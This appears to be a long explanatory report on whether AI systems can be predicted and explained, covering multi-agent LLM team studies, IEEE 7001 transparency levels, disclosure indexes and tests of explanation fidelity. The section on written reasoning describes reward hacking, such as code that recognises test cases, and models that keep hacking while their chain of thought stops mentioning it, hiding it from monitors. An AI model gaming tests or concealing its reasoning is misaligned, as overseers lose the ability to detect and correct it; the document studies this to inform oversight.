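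Such comparisons mix up the chance of an accident with the harm it can do. A bakery and a refinery may have equally complex processes, but a mistake in the bakery is unlikely to cause an explosion. Designs also vary within an industry, so one power station can be more tightly coupled than another.

A more basic problem is that Perrow may have rated the systems' complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. He acknowledged this possibility and wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity". Defining complexity as interactions that people cannot foresee is also circular, because it makes complex systems unpredictable by definition. His description of components that affect each other outside the normal sequence is less circular, because an engineer can look for such links before anything goes wrong.

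Leveson's theory has a similar weakness. After any accident, an investigator can say that a constraint was missing or not enforced. The theory is most useful as a design method, and its test is whether engineers who use it find more hazards before an accident than engineers who do not.

Perrow suggested using more rigorous concepts to test his ratings on new systems. Engineers could rate designs without seeing their accident records, and researchers could then compare the records of systems with similar hazards and amounts of use. The raters would have to decide which conditions to consider. Waymo's cars were loosely coupled to each other on an ordinary Saturday but tightly coupled when the lights went out, although Perrow held that complexity and coupling do not depend on when a system operates.

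## Teams of AI agents as a test of the claim

Researchers can give teams of AI agents the same task many times, using the same language model and changing only which agents exchange messages, and count the failures. This is close to rerunning an accident with different links between the components, which investigators cannot do. Most of these experiments measure how often a team succeeds, not how predictable its behavior is, but a few results bear on both.

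### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most comprehensive comparison so far. They revised the study in 2026 and published it in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
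- **Centralised:** an agent called the orchestrator divides the work among three others, checks their results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** three agents read one another's answers and debate them for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, office work, fixing software bugs and running a computer from the command line. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions. Each also had an equal reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per task, because a team might otherwise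 win simply by reasoning more.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Minecraft crafting, independent teams managed 17.0% and single agents 56.8%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news, but crafting tasks are not. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team's messages used up part of the budget.

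The table gives averages for each arrangement. The column comparing failures follows from the success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |
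| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |

The agents that never communicated did worst, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more connection means more error. The three kinds of team that communicated all came within 1.5 percentage points of the single agent.

The comparison is a little unfair to the independent teams, because their design had no way to choose between right and wrong answers. A majority vote might have helped. On the command-line tasks, independent teams did slightly better than single agents, while centralised teams did 19.2% worse. The averages in the table may not include these tasks, since the single-agent figure matches the average of the first four benchmarks alone.

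Links between agents reduced some kinds of error and added others. Independent agents overlooked something already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. But coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from zero in independent teams to 1.8% in centralised, 3.2% in decentralised and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The epidemic model of false statements includes only the harm that messages can do, whereas in these experiments agents that read or checked one another's work also caught mistakes.

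### What the amplification figures mean

Figures such as 17.2 come from traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did. Kim and colleagues describe the figures as measuring the extra work that coordination failures cause. A figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because single agents already failed more than half the time. Kim and colleagues put final error rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and the average success rates imply a range of 0.98 to 1.18.

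The definition is puzzling because the agents with the highest figure do not coordinate and had no recorded coordination failures. Kim and colleagues attribute the figure to the lack of any check to catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

They then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates a success rate from factors such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the amount of error amplification. With the other factors held constant, amplification alone had no significant effect (p = 0.658, where researchers usually require a value below 0.05), but its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022). High amplification was associated with worse results mainly on tasks that a single agent could already do well.

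Kim and colleagues present this combined effect as their second main finding in the journal version because it remains significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.030). However, it does not remain significant after their correction for testing 19 effects at once. The regression is also poorly suited to testing the effect, because it uses a single amplification figure for each of the five arrangements, regardless of model or task. The measures of overhead and duplicated work also have only one value per arrangement, and five arrangements are too few to separate the effects of these measures reliably.

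### Predicting which team will do best

The regression also tests predictability. On combinations left out of the fitting, it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates, but it picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. These results are compatible because picking the best arrangement requires only the right order. For example, if a formula forecasts success rates of 60% for one team and 50% for another, and the true rates are 40% and 20%, it picks the better team even though both forecasts are far too high.

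Measures of how the agents were linked explained little additional variation. A formula based only on the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation. Adding the coordination measures, the single agent's success rate and combinations of factors raised this to 37.3%.

The 87% also applies only to benchmarks that were used to fit the formula. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research, the formula recommended the hybrid team for all three, but it was not the best choice for any of them. But the forecasts for teams were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 13.8 for single agents. One would expect the opposite if links between agents made performance harder to predict, though this is weak evidence because the single-agent figure rests on just three forecasts.

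The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In 15 of 16 tests on the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent. Each test had only 20 tasks, and the statistical effect behind the threshold is no longer significant after correcting for the use of six benchmarks. The journal version calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

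*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service. A language model played a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Six other models handled the requests, either alone or as a team of an orchestrator, an agent that used the company's database and an adviser on company policy. The researchers registered their plan in advance and based the team's budget on what the single agent had spent.

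The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and company that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. In the two pairings where the rule predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

This result is stronger evidence against one team design than against teams in general. The orchestrator planned without seeing a description of the database tools, and the database agent departed in some way from about three-quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. When they used a different model as the customer, the team won the previously tied pairing by 10 points. A forecast of a team's performance may therefore depend as much on the people it serves as on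 the links between its agents.

Most of the models that Yang and Shi tested were small, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison with the strongest models of late 2026. Narrower studies have mixed results. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where they could help others at no loss to themselves, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Kim and colleagues had expected reasoning to get worse beyond three or four agents, but they assumed a fixed total budget.

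### Fourteen ways to fail

Success rates do not show what went wrong inside a team. Mert Cemri and colleagues studied this in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (2025) by classifying failures in traces. In an early version, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), human experts used 150 tasks to examine five open-source frameworks for building teams. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the data later grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, and a language model did the labelling.

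The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share of the failures in an analysis of more than 200 traces:

- **Specification (41.8%).** An agent disobeys its instructions, repeats steps or loses the history of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents (36.9%).** An agent withholds information, ignores a colleague's input or presses on when it should have asked for clarification.
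- **Checking (21.3%).** An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result.

Only the second group is mainly about links between agents, and some of its types, such as drifting away from the task, can affect a single agent too. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and found that agents often fail at a whole task even when they can do each part. In a travel-planning test, GPT-4 satisfied all the constraints in only 0.6% of plans, though it satisfied individual constraints far more often. A taxonomy of team failures can't show how many of them the links caused, because researchers would also have to give the same tasks to a single agent and compare the results.

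Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough without better organisation, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes. Evidence of poor checking supports their view. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer agents and found that approving a wrong result was the failure that best distinguished unsuccessful runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With two other models, the rates differed by 40 and 44 percentage points.

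The ways a team of agents can fail depend on how the agents are linked. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep some information private. Because each agent keeps its own record, these teams do not lose the shared history or repeat steps in the way Cemri and colleagues describe. Other failures arise only because the agents work for different people or have private information.

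If particular links lead to particular failures, knowing a team's structure should make its behaviour easier to predict. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases where teams had to estimate a probability. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later agents accepted weak evidence without checking it and gave a confident answer. In another, the agents criticised one another, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. The paper suggests that such failures may be predictable from the design alone, but a few cases cannot show how often the predictions would be right.

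### Does structure matter more than the model?

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for the importance of links. They argue that a team's safety depends on its topology, not on the size or alignment of its models. Topology here means who reads whom, in what order, and how the group reaches a decision. Alignment is how well the models' aims match what people want.

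They created 5,760 imaginary loan applications by combining names, ages, incomes, credit scores, visa statuses and loan sizes in every possible way. Four agents assessed each application: a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. All four ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. In the sequential version, each agent read the earlier opinions and the last one decided. In the parallel version, the four agents worked separately and a fifth agent, the judge, decided. The table shows how many applications the teams approved.

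| Model and number of weights | Orders tried | Lowest rate in sequence | Highest rate in sequence | Rate in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | Not given |

Changing only the order of the agents moved the large Llama team's approval rate by 21.7 percentage points. In a real bank, a change that large would decide the outcome for many applicants. A company that tested its team in one order and deployed it in another could see very different approval rates from those it measured in testing.

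The same table undermines the rest of the claim. With the larger Llama model, the effect of order shrank from 59 points to 21.7. Model size made an even bigger difference when the agents worked in parallel. The small model's team approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all other applicants, so its decisions barely distinguished good risks from bad. The large model's team approved between 75% and 90%, depending on the score. The experiment cannot show whether alignment matters, because the researchers never varied it.

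Bajaj and colleagues reply that larger models make matters worse in another way. Agents running on the small model agreed about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected 20% of errors. With large models, agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors. The researchers interpret this as each agent copying the one before. That is plausible, especially since the order still affected the result, but agents running on the same capable model might also agree because they would have reached the same judgment alone. Separating the two explanations would require comparing each agent's opinion in the sequence with its independent opinion on the same application.

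The evidence is also limited to one artificial task and models released in 2024. The paper gives the range for the larger models as 14 points in one place and more than 21 in another. Its practical advice, to test a team in several orders before using it, does not depend on the stronger claim.

The order in which agents speak can affect a team's decisions without making them unpredictable. Teams approved the fewest applications when the risk manager spoke first and the most when the data scientist did. Anyone who knew this pattern and the speaking order could forecast the approval rate better than someone who knew only which model the agents used.

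### Explaining what a team did

A bank that used such a team might have to tell an applicant why it refused the loan. LIME and SHAP, two common tools for explaining a model's output, analyse how the output depends on features of the input. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods like these, developed mainly for models that make one prediction at a time, fall short for systems that plan over many steps, store memories and coordinate several agents. A small early error can affect every later step, and an explanation of the last step will not show where the error began.

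Suppose the last agent in the bank's team refuses an application, and an engineer uses one of these tools on that agent. She might find that the refusal depended on the words "slightly elevated but acceptable" in an earlier agent's report. Bajaj and colleagues found that hedged wording of this kind increased refusals by 23%, compared with neutral wording of the same data. The explanation would be correct but incomplete, because those words came from the earlier agent rather than the applicant. The engineer would still have to find out why that agent used them.

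The cause might also be in the agents' shared memory. If one agent saved a note last month that employees of a certain company often default, another agent could read it today and refuse the loan. Nothing in today's application or messages would show where the idea came from.

The order in which the agents act could also be a cause. If the same application would have succeeded had the data scientist spoken first, then the order helped cause the refusal, even though it isn't on the application form.

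Vaassen's test for a cause, changing one thing and holding the others fixed, still works for a team. The engineer must apply it to the links between agents as well as the inputs, by rewriting a message, deleting a note or changing the order and then running the team again. She needs many runs of each version because the output of language models is usually partly random. She may also find that removing any one agent changes nothing, because two of them gave the same bad advice. Researchers who change one neuron at a time have the same difficulty.

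Zhu and colleagues want designers to build explanation into every stage of a system, from forming its goals to evaluating its results. A log of every message, memory, tool result and action would help, but someone would still have to interpret it. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models acting as judges can disagree about the cause of the same failure. A log may also contain the agents' written reasons, but these may not be trustworthy. When the agents belong to different companies, perhaps nobody has the complete log.

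### Checking the answer instead

Sometimes people can rely on a team's answer without predicting or explaining anything the agents did. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked it.

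A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic, and the check fails if any step does not. The result does not depend on which agent wrote a step, what the agent had read, or how many false ideas had circulated beforehand.

With a reliable checker, unpredictable agents can even be useful. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

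1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that at least one agent finds a correct proof is about 63% for 1,000 agents and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Nobody could predict which agent would succeed, but the checker would identify the correct proof afterwards. Without the checker, people would have 10,000 answers and no easy way to tell which were right.

Real agents are not independent, because those built on the same model may all fail in the same way. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams, that number stays below a fixed limit no matter how many agents join.

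Checking can replace prediction only if somebody can state exactly what counts as a correct answer. Even in mathematics, people have to read the theorem to make sure it is the one they wanted, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof works for a fluid under an outside force, but not that this was the right question to ask.

Software is an intermediate case. Programmers can test code that agents have written, but tests cover only some of the ways people will use it. Albayaydh and colleagues also note that researchers have found some benchmark tests not rigorous enough. Another agent can review the work, but agents often approve wrong results. Agents' checks help most when an answer has a clear form. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents checked one another made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where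 many answers were numbers.

No such check exists for a loan on the day of the decision. The bank finds out years later whether a borrower repaid, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have. It therefore has to rely on forecasts of how its team of AI agents will behave across many applications, and on explanations when somebody challenges a refusal.

A correct answer also doesn't show what the agents did along the way. Agents could delete somebody's files while producing a valid proof, and the proof checker would still accept the proof. When actions can do harm, people need to limit or predict them before they happen. The van's planner has about a second to decide whether to brake, and no one can check in that time whether the object in the road is a person or a sheet of plastic.

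## Measuring transparency and the quality of explanations

When nobody can check a decision before it takes effect, people must rely on the information that the system and its makers give them. A standard or an index can record how much of this information exists, but experiments are needed to test whether an explanation is true or helps anyone. Such experiments are hard to compare, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time does not exist.

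### The levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 was, its drafting group believed, the first standard on transparency. Because transparency has no physical unit, the standard uses a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Level 0 means no transparency. Each higher level describes a feature, document or process, and an assessor decides only whether it is present. A well-designed system of the time could easily reach level 1, but some of the higher levels needed techniques that were still being researched.

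Winfield and colleagues give the levels for two of the groups in *IEEE P7001*, in a shortened draft version that applies to robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to motors and brakes |
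| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's last action | A log that follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. For users, a designer may skip levels, for example by supplying the simulation without the written manual.

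For the public, level 1 requires a robot to identify itself as an autonomous system, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents showing how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels they may get source code and everything they need to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers are mostly about the company and include certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment and a complete audit trail.

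IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticises the simple recorders in driverless cars for showing what went wrong but not why. This is roughly the difference between levels 2 and 4 for investigators. The delivery van's log would probably reach level 2. It could reach level 4 by using a recognised format and recording "stopped because of a pedestrian", even though there was no pedestrian and no engineer could explain the detector's mistake.

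### Assessing a robot teddy bear

*IEEE P7001* includes a worked assessment of RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear. RoboTED has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, talks through an online chatbot and moves on motorised limbs. An earlier study of its ethical risks found, among other things, that a child might believe the bear cared for them, and that accidents would be almost impossible to investigate because the bear kept no log. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added a data logger.

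| Group | Levels met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, covering risks such as addiction and hacking, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it is switched on or wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the system and how the makers validated it |
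| Accident investigators | 2 | The added data logger |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment, which they can ask to see |

The assessment is easy to repeat, because two assessors will usually agree on whether a system has a data logger. But it doesn't show whether anybody learned anything. The bear meets level 1 for the public by announcing that it is a robot, even if a three-year-old doesn't know what a robot is. The category of users is also broad enough to include both parents, who can read about the danger of addiction in the manual, and the person most likely to become addicted, who may be too young to read.

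Summarising the assessment as a single number would hide differences that matter to each group. Using the highest level for each group, RoboTED scores 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.8. A hypothetical bear that reaches level 5 for investigators and level 4 for lawyers, but has no manual, never identifies itself as a robot and has no documents for certifiers, would also average 1.8. Parents would have good reason to prefer RoboTED, while an investigator would much prefer the other bear.

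The average also treats the levels as equal steps, but they are not. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gives a user a better manual, whereas it gives an investigator a record of the robot's own inputs and outputs instead of only a recording of its surroundings. The users' scale also has no defined level 5.

Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" with the standard would be misleading, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group. They recommend reporting all five results and using an ethical risk assessment to decide which level each group needs. In their other example, a company planning a cleaning robot for hospitals aims for level 3 for investigators. It decides against levels 4 and 5 because the robot will have only a few behaviours and will not learn. Recording why a higher level is unnecessary lets others challenge the decision.

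Higher levels of transparency can also have drawbacks. A fuller explanation of what RoboTED did might reveal personal information about the child who owns it, and disclosing more about a system could remove the secrecy that is often a first line of defence against hackers.

In 2021, the drafters considered the "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made them easy to imitate. RoboTED's chatbot could fluently answer any question about its behaviour, so an assessor checking for a "why did you just do that?" function would find one. But the standard's definition of transparency also requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and an assessor can't verify that just by trying the function.

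### Disclosure indexes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies instead of machines. It assesses 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and water. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

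The average score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so transparency seems to have fallen sharply, but part of the fall may come from changes in the index. It covered some companies for the first time, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

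The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into taking part. Those that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose practices the researchers had to look up, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

None of the 100 indicators measures whether anyone understands how the model turns a question into an answer. The closest measures whether the company has publicly described the model's architecture in detail. A company could publish its training data, code, weights, energy bills and organisation chart, earn nearly full marks, and still have no engineer who could explain why the model gave a particular answer. Conversely, the van's maker would score badly if it kept its hand-written planner secret, even if its programmers understood every rule.

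Disclosure can help people understand a model later. Shone and Dunlap could study what each neuron in a Llama model contributed because Meta had published the weights. A high score on a transparency index is better evidence that outsiders could investigate a system than that anyone has explained it.

The 2025 AI Agent Index found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields (45 for each of 30 AI agents), or about 17%. The gaps are concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, and 23 agents have had no third-party testing. The overall percentage hides this concentration, much as an average of the IEEE levels would.

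Only four of the agents have their own system card, a document about a system's design and safety. Many developers document only the underlying language model. Leon Staufer, who led the update of the index, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that behaviour critical to safety emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. A detailed report on the model alone can therefore leave readers badly informed about the agent.

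### Testing whether an explanation is true

A fidelity test changes whatever the explanation identifies as a cause and measures whether the output changes. It applies Vaassen's idea of a cause to the explanation itself. Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined two such measures in 2020, in a benchmark for language models called ERASER. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its answer for input x, and let S be the part of the input that the explanation names. Then

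comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

If an explanation is good, removing the part of the input it cites should greatly reduce the model's confidence, and keeping only that part should reduce it very little. Suppose an autonomous van's detector is 70% confident that a plastic sheet is a pedestrian, and the explanation cites the sheet's upright outline. Engineers blur the outline, and the confidence falls to 20%. They then restore it and blur everything else, and the confidence is 65%. Comprehensiveness is the first drop from the original confidence, 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05, so the outline seems to be most of the reason. The engineers should also blur other areas of the same size, in case the detector loses confidence whenever any part of an image is blurred.

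If the detector has never seen a blurred image, its confidence may also fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because something important is missing. Sara Hooker and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They tested methods of making heatmaps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and the test images with a uniform colour, then trained a new network on the altered images so that blank areas were no longer unfamiliar. If the heatmaps had found the important pixels, the new network should have done much worse than one trained on images with pixels removed at random.

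Many popular methods were no better than random choice at identifying important pixels, and only certain methods that average many heatmaps of the same image clearly did better. Images also contained a great deal of repetition. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified about 77% of test images correctly. When retrained with 90% of the pixels removed at random, it still classified about 64% correctly.

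The retraining experiment is strong evidence against trusting a heatmap just because it looks sensible. It is less conclusive about whether any particular heatmap was false, because the retrained network is a different network and may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. The experiment shows whether the marked pixels contained information that other pixels did not, which is not quite the same as whether the original network relied on them. To explain why a particular van stopped, engineers still need to test the detector that was in that van.

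### Written reasons and a misleading improvement

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation, and researchers can test it by adding something to the prompt that may change the answer and checking whether the text mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the test shows that an explanation can be detailed and sensible and still leave out what changed the answer.

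Such a test can also give a false impression of progress if training affects the text directly. Models in training sometimes find ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. If training also discourages a model from writing about such shortcuts, the model may keep taking them without mentioning them.

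*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that Google analysed. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured the problem by how openly the model discussed shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that it had greatly diminished.

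Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as signs of hacking did, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would have hacked more while using far fewer of the words a monitor might search for.

The run was not part of any model that Google released. Google examined a comparable run after removing the model's reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This makes it more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though two runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

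Researchers could detect the problem only because they could recognise hacks from the solutions themselves, without relying on the model's account of them. A measure based on the written reasons alone would have missed it. The same applies to any system trained to produce good explanations. If a delivery company rewarded its vans for explanations that customers rated highly, the ratings would probably rise, but they would not show whether the explanations had become more accurate.

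Anthropic has repeatedly put such pressure on its models' reasoning by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that these accidents can mislead researchers, who might see a model behave badly but conclude that this was unintentional because its reasoning showed no sign of intent. If developers then start training a later model on that reasoning, the new model could partly inherit the habit of leaving out such signs. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report does not depend much on reading its models' reasoning.

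Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, but nobody knew that when it came out because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not yet exist.

### Testing whether people can predict the system

Even a true explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. In most simulatability tests, people try to predict what a system will do, and researchers compare their accuracy with and without explanations. Tigges and colleagues used a version of this test to check whether another model could predict a neuron's activity from a short description.

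The test is easy to design badly. If participants see the explanation "it braked because of a pedestrian" while they are guessing whether the van braked, they can answer correctly without understanding the system. They can also do well by guessing the right answer to the question the system was given, since a good system will usually give that answer.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted whether a model would label a film review positive or negative, and others predicted whether it would guess that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, students studied examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output for new examples without them. In the other, they saw an input, the output and an explanation, and predicted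 what the model would do if the input changed slightly. They chose examples so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so knowing the right answer did not help students predict the output.

More than 2,000 responses gave clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. The explanation tool LIME improved predictions about income by roughly 11 percentage points. A method that showed a similar case from the training data helped students predict the effect of changes. The other combinations of method and task gave no clear improvement, though some may have had small benefits that a study of this size could not detect.

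The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped. This is a serious problem for any company that evaluates its explanations with a satisfaction survey. It is also a problem for Héder's proposal to find out which systems people feel they can predict.

An explanation can score well on simulatability and badly on fidelity, or the reverse. Suppose the remote staff are told that the van stops for anything that flaps, when the detector responds to pale, upright shapes. In a town where most such shapes are plastic sheets, this false explanation would help the staff predict stops until the van came to a snowman, which is pale and upright but does not flap. A complete list of the thousands of neurons involved might be true but help nobody. A good explanation has to pass both tests, and the simulatability test has to include unfamiliar cases such as snowmen.

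### Showing operators more of the system's reasoning

Predicting what a system will do is seldom an operator's main job. Someone in charge of several unmanned vehicles has to decide quickly whether to follow the software's advice, and extra information takes time to read. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided the information such software can display into three levels. Level 1 covers the software's goals and proposed plan, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

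Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in a simulation reported in 2016. Thirty participants directed a group of air, ground and sea vehicles. For every mission, the software recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each display level. In three of the eight, the software lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so its best plan was wrong and the participant should have chosen the second.

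Participants accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones as the display included more of the reasoning and predictions. Their response times and workload did not increase. Their trust in the software also rose, which was reasonable here because they were using it better.

More information doesn't always help, however. In an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues at the same laboratory, participants guided a convoy while software suggested route changes, some of which were wrong. When they saw no reasons, they often accepted bad suggestions. Seeing the reason for each suggestion made them less complacent. But when the display also showed how old the software's information was, they became complacent again. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity, because participants could not easily tell what the extra information meant for their decision.

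These results are compatible if an operator's ability to use the information matters, rather than the number of items. The highest transparency level in Mercado's study included predictions that helped people compare two plans. Showing a report's age may also help, but only if the operator knows how quickly the report goes out of date.

How well such findings apply outside a laboratory is less certain. Mercado's software was wrong in three missions out of eight, so participants had good reason to read its explanations carefully. In Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may stop reading the explanations. A test with frequent errors could therefore overestimate how much a display will help with rare ones.

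### Detecting overconfidence

*IEEE P7001* describes a concern during the drafting of IEEE 7001 that transparency could make people too confident. It cites a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues of how data scientists use two common explanation tools. The researchers interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some treated the existence of a chart as a reason to think the model was ready to use.

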